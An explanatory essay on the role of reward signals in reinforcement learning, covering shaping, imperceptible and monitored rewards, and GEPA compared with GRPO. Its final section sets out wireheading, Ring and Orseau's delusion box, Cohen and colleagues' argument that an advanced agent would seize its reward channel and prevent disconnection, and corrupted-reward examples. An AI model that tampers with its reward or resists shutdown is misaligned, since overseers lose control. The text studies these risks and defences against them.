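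Wyeth and Hutter's computability result is fairly reassuring. No program can calculate AIXI's values exactly, but a program can approximate them from below. Its estimates keep rising towards the true value, though we never know how close they are. With the Choquet integral, if a utility function over infinite histories is non-negative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below. The result can fail if stopping means death and some rewards are negative, because stopping then spares the agent future losses. An estimate that gave credit for stopping may have to come down when the program turns out to continue.

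A more important difference is that bounded rewards with a fixed discount have a bounded total, while an arbitrary utility function may have no upper limit. If it has none, de Blanc's result about undefined expected utility applies. As programs get longer, the agent's probability for them can shrink only at some computable rate, but the utility they can generate grows faster than any computable function. The sum for expected utility therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. More evidence doesn't help, because after any finite history there are still programs that fit it and go on to produce enormous utilities.

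This is a good argument for bounded utility, but it has little bearing on whether a separate reward channel is needed, because a designer can also bound a utility function that the agent holds directly. A reward channel also doesn't keep utility bounded if the designer cancels the discounting with ever larger rewards, as the construction from changes in utility may require. De Blanc thinks the most philosophically questionable assumption in his proof is that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. He compares this to caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than the people themselves.

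### When the designer knows something the agent doesn't

Under the second premise, an agent can hold any utility function, but someone has to supply it. The guard robot's owner may recognise a good patrol on seeing one without being able to write a rule that covers every patrol in advance. The owner can instead convey the goal piece by piece, by pressing keys while the robot works. If the robot treats the key presses as ordinary observations and adds them up, its utility function is fixed, but the robot still needs the keypad to learn what the owner wants.

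The designer may also observe things the agent doesn't. Bowling and colleagues address this case by extending their theorem from subjective to objective goals, applying the axioms to preferences over sequences that include the designer's experiences. A goal can therefore be consistent even if the agent's observations don't determine whether it has been achieved. They note that this setting also covers designers who convey their preferences by means other than a reward signal, such as giving demonstrations, ranking trajectories or interacting with the agent in some other way.

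The lock that the owner can see on camera but the robot can't sense illustrates the value of such a signal. A push locks the door with probability 0.8, and the robot has time for one more. That push would lower utility by 0.3, and a locked door adds 1.

| Policy | Chance that the door locks | Expected cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push once | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always push twice | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
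| Push again only if the owner reports a failure | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Without the owner's report, the robot can still hold the right goal in the averaged form, with a score of 0.8 after one push and 0.66 after two, but it can't follow the best policy. A green light on the lock would be just as useful as a reward, because the robot benefits from the information regardless of which input carries it. The robot needs the owner's signal only when it can't get that information any other way.

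### Rewards that the agent never perceives

An agent can also pursue a goal without receiving rewards or being able to calculate them from what it has seen. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy studies agents that can only estimate the reward by doing an experiment, which may take substantial resources. In one of her examples, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually won't see the result, although somebody could in principle go and check.

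Some goals of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose an agent has two levers, one of which always earns 1 and the other 0, but nothing it can observe depends on which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, ½ for either lever, leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. The two rewards are therefore equivalent by the standard of the redundancy argument.

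Kosoy shows that averaging the hidden rewards changes the agent's regret, which learning theorists use to measure its performance. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected return and that of a benchmark agent that knows the true environment from the start. With the hidden rewards, the benchmark earns 1 per pull and the agent earns ½ on average, so the regret grows by ½ with each pull. With the averaged rewards, the benchmark also earns only ½, so the regret is zero. The averaging therefore makes it look as if the agent has nothing left to learn, even though it can never find out how to earn 1 per pull.

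To exclude such goals, Kosoy defines a reward on what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every future observation for every way the agent might act, so two states differ only if some experiment could statistically tell them apart. The reward must vary continuously with the state and, in keeping with the vNM theorem, respect averages. If a state is empirically the same as a coin toss between two others, its reward must be halfway between theirs. Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when some experiment can estimate it. The experiment must be certain to end, and there must be a way to score its result so that the average score equals the reward of the starting state.

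The experiment may be one the agent should rarely run. Kosoy imagines an agent, Clippy, that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box and uses levers on the outside to shape the scrap metal in it. Opening a shutter shows the metal's shape but also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins that shape. Clippy can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time, because it can keep only paperclips it never looks at.

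The reward can be imperceptible even if the agent sees everything around it. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. Suppose it has 100 steps, sorts one ball per step and earns a reward of 1 for each ball in the right bin. If it guesses, it gets either all or none right, for an average of 50. If it first spends two steps weighing one ball of each metal, it gets 98. The robot never observes its reward in either case. Kosoy proves a bound on regret for finite environments in which the agent sees the full state, the experiment's expected length is limited and no mistake is irreversible.

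This framework can't express every goal either. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save its client only by blocking a bullet, which will destroy the robot. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever afterwards, the client's survival and the client's death are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Kosoy notes that allowing completely unobservable rewards would solve this, but the agent would then no longer be guaranteed to be able to learn. A reward channel wouldn't help the destroyed robot, although its designers could still score the outcome and use the score to train the next one.

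### Where the goal comes from

The redundancy argument is sound as a claim about representation. If the agent keeps the same information, a dedicated reward input adds no goals that a utility function over histories can't already express, and Kosoy's agents can pursue some goals without any reward input. But the argument doesn't show that designers can do without a signal. Abel and Ho describe reward as a "communicative mechanism" for a preference, and a message is redundant only if the recipient already knows its content. A designer who removes the reward channel has to write the utility function in advance, specify what counts as evidence about it, or give the agent an experiment that reveals it. Premise 2 assumes that one of these has already succeeded.

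## What does a reward signal do for learning?

Under the redundancy argument, two reward functions are interchangeable if they rank policies the same way. But a learner that knows neither the building nor the goal has to discover the ranking through experience, and some reward functions make this much easier than others.

### The same goal at different speeds

Suppose a robot starts in cell 1, at the closed end of a three-cell corridor with an exit just past cell 3. It can step forward or back, and a step back from cell 1 leaves it where it is. The reward is 1 for stepping out and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The robot's estimates of each action's value start at zero, and it chooses at random between actions with equal estimates. The estimates all stay at zero until it first reaches the exit, so until then it moves at random. Reaching the exit for the first time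 takes 12 steps on average, and in a corridor with 100 cells it takes 10,100.

Designers often add extra rewards to guide the agent, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the goal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a run from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted extras add up to

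[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate utilities did when we built rewards from changes in utility. If the exit has a potential of 0, the return of every run that ends there changes by −Φ(s₀). The same is true of a run that never ends if the potentials are bounded, because γⁿ shrinks to 0. Since the agent can't choose where it starts, the ranking of policies doesn't change, so the optimal ones stay optimal.

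For the corridor, let the potentials of the three cells be 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are the best returns available from each:

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Cell 3 to exit | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Cell 1, back into the wall | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
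| Cell 3 to cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

Walking straight out used to return 0.81 and now returns 0. A run that goes back once from cell 2 used to return 0.656 and now returns −0.154, so both returns have fallen by 0.81. But the robot now gets a penalty as soon as it steps the wrong way, and it makes this mistake at most once in each cell. With potentials chosen the same way, it would leave the 100-cell corridor within 299 steps.

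The speed comes from the designer's knowledge of where the exit is, and that knowledge doesn't have to arrive as reward. A common learning rule, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and moves it by a fraction of the error r + γ maxQ(s′, b) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the next actions b. With the shaping terms included, the error is

r + γ max[Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

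This is the ordinary error for a learner whose estimates are Q + Φ. A robot without shaping therefore learns in exactly the same way if its initial estimates are Φ(s) instead of zero. In this case the redundancy argument holds even for learning, because the designer can provide the same help through the robot's initial estimates.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy. If the task is known, more changes are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set. For example, an obvious shaping reward for the corridor gives the robot 0.5 for every step towards the exit and no penalty for stepping back. Walking straight out then returns about 2.2, but shuttling between cells 1 and 2 forever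 returns about 2.6. Similarly, in the 1990s, designers rewarded an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in loops.

Designers still use rewards without this guarantee because they can greatly speed up learning. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained agents for the video game Dota 2 with a weighted sum of several signals from the game. An agent rewarded only for winning and penalised only for losing "trained an order of magnitude slower" and stalled for a while midway. In the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers found that an agent rewarded for progress around the track would follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision to overtake it, so they added a reward for passing.

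### When a different goal works better

Potential-based shaping keeps the designer's ranking of policies, but a limited agent may do better with a reward that changes that ranking. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the reward that drives an agent's learning from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life. It defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. This reward depends on how the agent learns as well as on the fitness function.

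In their first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and only steps when it isn't hungry add to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. The locations of food and water change from one life to the next, so each animal has to learn where to go.

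Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst while the animal was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. Larger penalties made the animal thirsty less often but left it too little time to eat. An animal that cares slightly about avoiding thirst, even though this has no value in itself, ends up better fed than one that cares only about food, because it doesn't have to learn through a long chain of consequences that water is useful.

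In the second experiment, the animal had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the animal practised while there was nothing to eat and could eat as soon as food appeared. With the best fitness-based reward, the animal began to learn that boxes were worth opening only at step 10,000.

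These results are about limited learners. With unlimited time, a method that finds the optimal policy for any reward would not need a thirst penalty. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, conclude more generally that the designer of a limited agent can gain by giving it a goal that differs from the designer's own. This counts against copying the designer's utility function into the agent, since that function may be a poor one to learn from. But finding a better one takes a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues had to simulate many lives for each of their 3,240 candidates, and someone still had to specify fitness. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, nest the search for a good policy within the search for a good reward.

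### Is the signal the goal, or evidence about it?

In the food experiment, the reward was a means of producing something else. The standard theory instead uses one number both to correct the agent's estimates and to define what the agent tries to maximise. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that these two roles are separate in humans and other animals.

The first role is clearest in temporal-difference learning, a method that updates an estimate of future reward after every step. Leaving out discounting, the error after moving from s to s′ is

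δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

and the learner raises V(s) if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. When a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, δ is positive, so the sound comes to predict something good. The signal has to be simple enough to be innate. But if the signal is also the goal, science and love are worthwhile only as ways of triggering it, which de Font-Reaulx finds implausible. Nor does he think that reward can be the satisfaction of goals people acquire, because learning a new goal already requires a target to learn from.

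On the usual, constitutive reading, reward makes an outcome valuable to the agent. De Font-Reaulx proposes an evidential reading, in which a hidden parameter θ determines the "basic value" of each step and reward signals are observations that depend on θ. The agent estimates basic value from these signals, as it estimates distance from the light reaching its eyes. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the signal always gives the basic value exactly.

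Suppose the guard robot has done NN ten times. The owner pressed 0 after each of the first three patrols, and then a cat slept on the 1 key through the other seven, so the average signal for NN is 0.7. Once the robot learns about the cat, it can stop expecting 1s after the cat has gone, on either reading. On the constitutive reading, however, those seven patrols were still good. On the evidential reading, the seven 1s aren't evidence about the owner's goal, so the robot can drop them and lower its estimate for NN to 0. On this reading it can also learn from things that aren't rewards. De Font-Reaulx's example is someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less, without having tasted it.

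De Font-Reaulx shows that the estimates in temporal-difference learning still converge to the true values if the signal's errors average out to zero for every step, at least when the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. They don't converge to the true values if the signal is systematically wrong, as when the goal is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Calling the signal evidence doesn't fix this, because the agent also needs a sound idea of how the signal can go wrong, or some other source of information. The designer has to provide one of these, as with Dewey's value learners.

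### When no reward arrives

The two readings also disagree about a step with no signal. Monitored MDPs formalise this case by modelling settings in which the agent only sometimes sees its reward. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a second process, the monitor, can hide it from the agent, though not falsify it. The agent maximises the sum of all rewards, seen and unseen, plus any positive or negative reward from the monitor itself. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that an ordinary MDP is the case in which the monitor shows every reward.

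*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who supplies a robot's rewards and then leaves. The robot's task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two products, one worth 1 per use to its owner and the other worth 0, and doesn't know which is which. It has 20 steps, and having the owner watch costs 0.2 per step. There are two natural ways to count what it achieves:

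- If unseen rewards count, the robot should ask the owner to watch once and then work alone. Its expected total is 0.5 + 19 − 0.2 = 19.3.
- If only delivered rewards count, working alone is worth nothing. The robot keeps the owner watching for all 20 steps, for a total of 0.5 + 19 − 4 = 15.5.

Both robots learn which product is better after one step. The second wastes the owner's time because it treats the reward signal as the goal of its work.

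Agents need to explore differently when rewards are hidden than when they are rare. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that an agent with sparse rewards still sees every reward, even if most are zero. In a monitored MDP, where rewards can be hidden, the agent may have to take an otherwise bad action, such as walking to a button that switches the monitor on, before it can learn anything about the task.

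When some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be best if each of those rewards had its lowest possible value. Their algorithm alternates between runs that search for rewards not yet observed and runs that follow the best policy found so far, assuming the lowest possible value for any reward still hidden. It did better than the previous leading method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. When a monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, giving the algorithm a model of the monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by about 30%.

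Assuming the worst about rewards it can't observe can make an agent miss good outcomes. In one test environment, the hidden rewards were −10, so avoiding them was right. In another example, an unobservable path leads either to a snake or to treasure, and the agent avoids it even if it leads to treasure. If the agent can learn where the path leads only from rewards, experience can never correct this mistake. An agent that could also learn from a map or a written warning might do better, but the truthful monitor provides no such evidence.

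### "Reward is enough"

A learner with a scalar goal can still learn from evidence other than reward. This matters for the "reward is enough" hypothesis, that intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that maximises the cleanliness of a kitchen. The robot has to recognise dirty utensils, move them, remember where they go and persuade children to make less mess, but its designers don't need a separate objective for each ability.

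Silver and colleagues claim that abilities arise without anyone rewarding them directly, as long as the environment is rich enough to require them. They distinguish this from the trivial point that, for any chosen behaviour, some reward can produce it. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

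A perfect maximiser would need these abilities, but a real learner might not acquire them in a reasonable time. Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent good at learning by trial and error would develop general intelligence in a rich environment. They also say that an agent can't learn from a long or endless stream of experience without feedback along the way. The Dota agents and the animal with its boxes suggest that the choice of feedback can make a large difference to learning.

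Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to learn mostly from their own interaction with the world. They argue that when experts rate an agent's answer before anyone acts on it, the agent can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty, but not from an expert who only judges the recipe.

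Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single measurement such as heart rate would be a poor goal for a general assistant. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later satisfaction would adjust the combination. This is scalarisation with learned weights. The user doesn't have to choose the weights, but they still determine how much sleep a thousand steps are worth, and they can be only as good as the user's feedback allows.

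### How much can one number teach?

Critics of learning from reward alone can put a figure on how little it conveys. Suppose an agent gets 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, and succeeds with probability p. The average information in the result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A reward that only marks success or failure gives an agent at most 1 bit of information per episode on average, which happens when the probability of success is ½. When that probability is 0.01, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A success then provides 6.6 bits but is rare, and each failure provides about 0.014 bits because the agent expected it. Identifying one of a million equally likely strategies takes about 20 bits, so at 0.08 bits per episode an agent needs roughly 250 episodes on average, even if it uses the information perfectly.

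Real learners use the reward signal much less well than an ideal learner would. An episode may contain thousands of actions, and the result doesn't identify which of them mattered. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, notes that a reward belongs only to a moment in time, so what an agent learns from it depends on how the agent divides up the world. If the guard robot gets a reward of 1 after checking the north door and then the south door, but its states don't record the first check, it can only credit the south door.

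These figures are limits on what the agent can learn from the reward, but it can also learn from its observations. A grayscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, contains 80,000 bits before compression. Much of that is repetitive or irrelevant, but a robot can learn how doors and corridors work by predicting what the camera will show next, without any reward. If it then has to find out which of 1,024 rooms its owner wants it to guard, 10 bits from the reward are enough in principle.

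In Silver and Sutton's proposal, an agent with a scalar objective can still learn about much more than reward, because it builds a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward. A health assistant might predict how a recommendation would change the user's sleep and what the user would say next, and then choose between recommendations by predicted reward. Silver and colleagues likewise count an agent's ability to predict features of future observations as part of its knowledge. The scalar determines which predicted future is best, but the agent can learn most of what it knows from its other observations.

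An agent can also learn more from the rewards themselves. Ordinary value learning estimates the average return, while distributional value learning estimates the probability of each possible return. If Z(s, a) stands for the random return from taking action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(s′, a′),

where R is the next reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Suppose one corridor always leads to a return of 5, and another leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them, and an ordinary value learner assigns both a 5. A distributional learner has to predict different things for the two corridors, so its neural network has a reason to tell them apart. That may help later if one of them changes.

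C51, an algorithm from 2017, represents the distribution of returns with 51 possible values. On a large set of Atari video games, it clearly outperformed comparable agents that learned only the average return. C51 still chooses actions by the average alone, so the extra numbers don't add a new goal. The advantage seems to come from what the neural network learns while predicting them, because in a small problem with a separate entry for every state, learning the distribution can give the same averages as learning the averages directly.

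### Written feedback against scores

Language models provide a more direct test because their training often discards feedback. A program that fails to compile gets a reward of 0, even though the compiler reported which line was wrong and why. In a file of 1,024 lines, the line number alone can provide up to 10 bits of information.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, uses only the score. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no difference in score to learn from. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all the attempts in a group of eight fail about 92% of the time.

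*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with a method that uses text as well as scores. The method, also called GEPA, improves a model's prompts, the written instructions it gets with each task, without changing its weights. A language model reads a record of some attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as error messages or the criteria an answer failed to meet. It then proposes a new prompt, which GEPA keeps if scores improve on a small batch of tasks.

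They tested both methods on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each task:

| Task | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
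| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with between a third and a thirteenth as many attempts. It used most of its attempts only to check how good a prompt was, and needed 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best results. GRPO scored six points higher on AIME-2025, but that is a difference of only about two problems on a 30-problem test. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is also too small to mean much.

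The comparison changes several things at once. GRPO adjusts weights and GEPA rewrites instructions, and a few good instructions may be all that a task like HotpotQA needs. Many of GEPA's prompts read like practical advice. One includes instructions to search for documents that the first search missed and not to rephrase the original question. Mathematics may depend more on skills that a prompt can't supply.

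GEPA also keeps every prompt that is best on at least one problem, unless another prompt dominates it. It chooses which of these to improve at random, favouring prompts that lead on more problems. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always improving the prompt that has the best average, using the first four tasks in the table. The simpler rule raised the mean score from 48.8% to 54.9%, while GEPA's own rule raised it to 61.3%, so about half of the improvement depended on keeping a separate score for each problem during the search. Even the simpler rule beat GRPO's 51.1% on these tasks, which is some evidence that the written feedback helped. Isolating its effect would require running the same search without the explanations.

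Other methods that rewrite prompts are a closer comparison because they also leave the weights unchanged. On GPT-4.1 Mini, a proprietary OpenAI model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%. MIPROv2, which optimises instructions together with worked examples, reached 58.7%, and TextGrad, which according to the GEPA paper always builds on the best prompt so far, reached 59.1%. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts reached 66.4% on this model, but with the same settings on Qwen3 8B, the variant cut the IFBench score to 28.2%, well below where the model started. In early experiments on writing code for specialised AMD chips, GEPA used compiler errors to look up relevant passages in technical manuals, and the average use of the chip's vector hardware by GPT-4o's code rose from 4.3% to 30.5%. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) continues this research by studying the basic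 operations for optimising a model's context.

None of this requires a richer goal. Agrawal and colleagues define success for both methods as the expected value of one score between 0 and 1, and GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score. The text only helps GEPA find that prompt in fewer attempts, and it helps because the language model can already interpret compiler errors. A network that starts with random weights couldn't use the error message, but it could still learn from a score of 0.

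## Does a separate reward signal invite tampering?

A capable learner may be able to change the process that produces its score. Suppose the guard robot's owner scores each patrol on a keypad in the hall. The robot can earn a 1 by checking both doors, but it could also press the key itself or splice a wire into the cable. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces or delivers reward to get more of it. In the extreme case, called wireheading, the agent takes over the channel and sends itself the maximum reward from then on. The name refers to electrodes in the brain, like those James Olds and Peter Milner used in 1954 to reward rats with electrical stimulation.

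### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, studies wireheading in agents modelled on AIXI. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and converts each real observation into the one the agent receives. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a choice of how the box works. The box represents any control an agent has over its own inputs, such as splicing a cable or putting a sticker over a camera lens.

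An agent that maximises reward will set its reward to 1, the maximum, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it would get by ignoring the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most r̄P + (1 − P), even if every step earns the full reward in worlds without a box. So the agent starts using the box, at the latest, when

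P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 per step on average, this threshold is two-thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

This agent only has to fake one number, so it can leave the rest of its observations intact and stay well informed about the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program too. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program always delivers a reward of 0, they argue that the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. With its reward fixed at 1, the agent can only lose reward by losing its program. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI's reward channel.

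### Would an advanced agent look for the cable?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have a reason to go looking for one. If the guard robot has always received a 1 after a good patrol and a 0 after a bad one, it can explain its rewards in two ways:

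- The reward is 1 whenever the robot has checked both doors.
- The reward is 1 whenever the cable carries a 1.

The owner means the first interpretation, but every reward so far also fits the second. No later reward can refute the second, because all rewards arrive through the cable.

The robot can test the second explanation by pressing the key after a bad patrol. Suppose it has 10,000 patrols left, receives an average reward of 0.9 per patrol and gives the second explanation a probability of 1%. It loses at most about one patrol's reward by testing. If the second explanation is right, controlling the key raises the average reward from 0.9 to 1, so the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. The test is therefore worth doing, and it will succeed because the key does control the reward.

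From then on, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from disconnecting the cable, and extra resources can always make an interruption slightly less likely. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently capable agent of this kind.

The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen restates in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. For each one, he estimates the chance that it fails for at least a certain share of very advanced agents whose builders made no effort to avoid it:

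| Assumption | A way it could fail | Share of agents | Chance that it fails for at least that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It never considers where reward comes from | 5% | 10% |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers keep it close to human behaviour | 40% | 40% |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the "cable" explanation | It knows only a simple world, such as a chessboard | 35% | 25% |
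| 4. Testing the two explanations is cheap | It plans only a short way ahead | 30% | 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules a feat out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | Its builders seal it in with its operator | 10% | 15% |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | People keep control anyway | 1% | 5% |

Cohen gives a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. After also accounting for the chances that laws, surveillance or general caution prevent the danger, he puts the probability of catastrophe at 39% or more. These estimates are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, and he describes them as deliberately optimistic.

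Some of the assumptions are much safer than others. The sixth is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". The third depends on what the agent has experienced. For a program that has only seen chess positions, "winning earns reward" is far simpler than an explanation that includes a planet, a computer and the memory cell that holds the result. If the longer explanation takes 100 extra bits to state, AIXI would start with odds of about 10³⁰ to one against it. Cohen accepts that a chess program may violate this assumption. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to model people and computers, so the physical explanation adds little to the length of its model.

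The fourth assumption is less likely to hold for agents with short planning horizons. If the guard robot cares only about its next five patrols, the expected gain from testing the key falls below 0.01, while the loss from testing it stays the same. Cohen agrees that short horizons would help, but expects many builders to want agents that plan for the long term. The second assumption could fail without developers intending it, because they often penalise a model for drifting from a policy that imitates people. Cohen expects this penalty to become much less useful once agents generally outperform people.

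The fifth assumption is the most questionable, because it treats the lack of an impossibility argument as good evidence that an advanced agent could succeed. Cohen has designed an agent that avoids this assumption. The agent shares a sealed room with its operator, and any threat to the seal ends the episode, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can raise its reward before the episode ends.

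### Rewards that are wrong in some places

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats tampering and accidental errors as one problem. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game collected a high reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

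Their model gives each state s a true reward R(s) and an observed reward

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s)),

where the corruption function Cₛ describes what happens to the signal in that state. In the shower, Cₛ turns every reward into 1. Where the sensor works, it changes nothing. The agent sees only R̂, but its regret, the shortfall against an agent that knows the true environment, depends on R.

If corruption of the reward signal can take any form, no learning method can guarantee good results. For every world with true reward R(s), there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. Suppose one of two posts shows a reward of 1 and the other shows 0. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays at the first post gets a true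 reward of 100 in one world and 0 in its mirror. If it divides its time evenly, it gets 50 in each, which is 50 short of the best possible. No policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall. This shortfall is called regret, and the no-free-lunch theorem is that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

Even if corruption is rare, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the true reward available to it. Everitt and colleagues prove this for some environments with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones. If n states are at risk of corruption, the agent's average loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 when n is 10. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, as in de Font-Reaulx's evidential reading, can do just as badly. With no way to learn which states are corrupt, it settles on the observed value it considers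 the best sign of a high true reward, and that value may come from a corrupt state.

An ordinary learner sees the reward for a state only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the learner therefore has no other observation that would reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent also learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state.

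For example, a robot can stand guard in a lobby, a yard or a boiler room, with true rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Steam in the boiler room damages its receiver, so every report it receives there reads 1. It knows that at most one room is corrupt, but not which. With decoupled feedback, it receives these reports:

| Where the robot is | Report on the lobby | Report on the yard | Report on the boiler room |
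|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yard | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Boiler room | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary learner sees only the reward each room reports for itself, which is 0.8 in the lobby, 0.5 in the yard and 1 in the boiler room. Any of these numbers could be wrong, and a robot that trusts them all will stay in the boiler room. Over 100 steps, its observed reward is 100 but its true reward is 0, while the lobby would have given it 80. With decoupled feedback, the robot also gets reports on each room from the other rooms, so it can take the majority value. The reports from the lobby and the yard both give the boiler room a value of 0, so the robot rejects the boiler room's report on itself and guards the lobby.

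If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states, since most of those observations must be correct, or from one state that it knows is not corrupt. If the agent can also move freely between states, its average regret shrinks to zero. Feedback about other states could come from watching a supervisor's choices, from stories about other situations or from occasional careful evaluations by a person.

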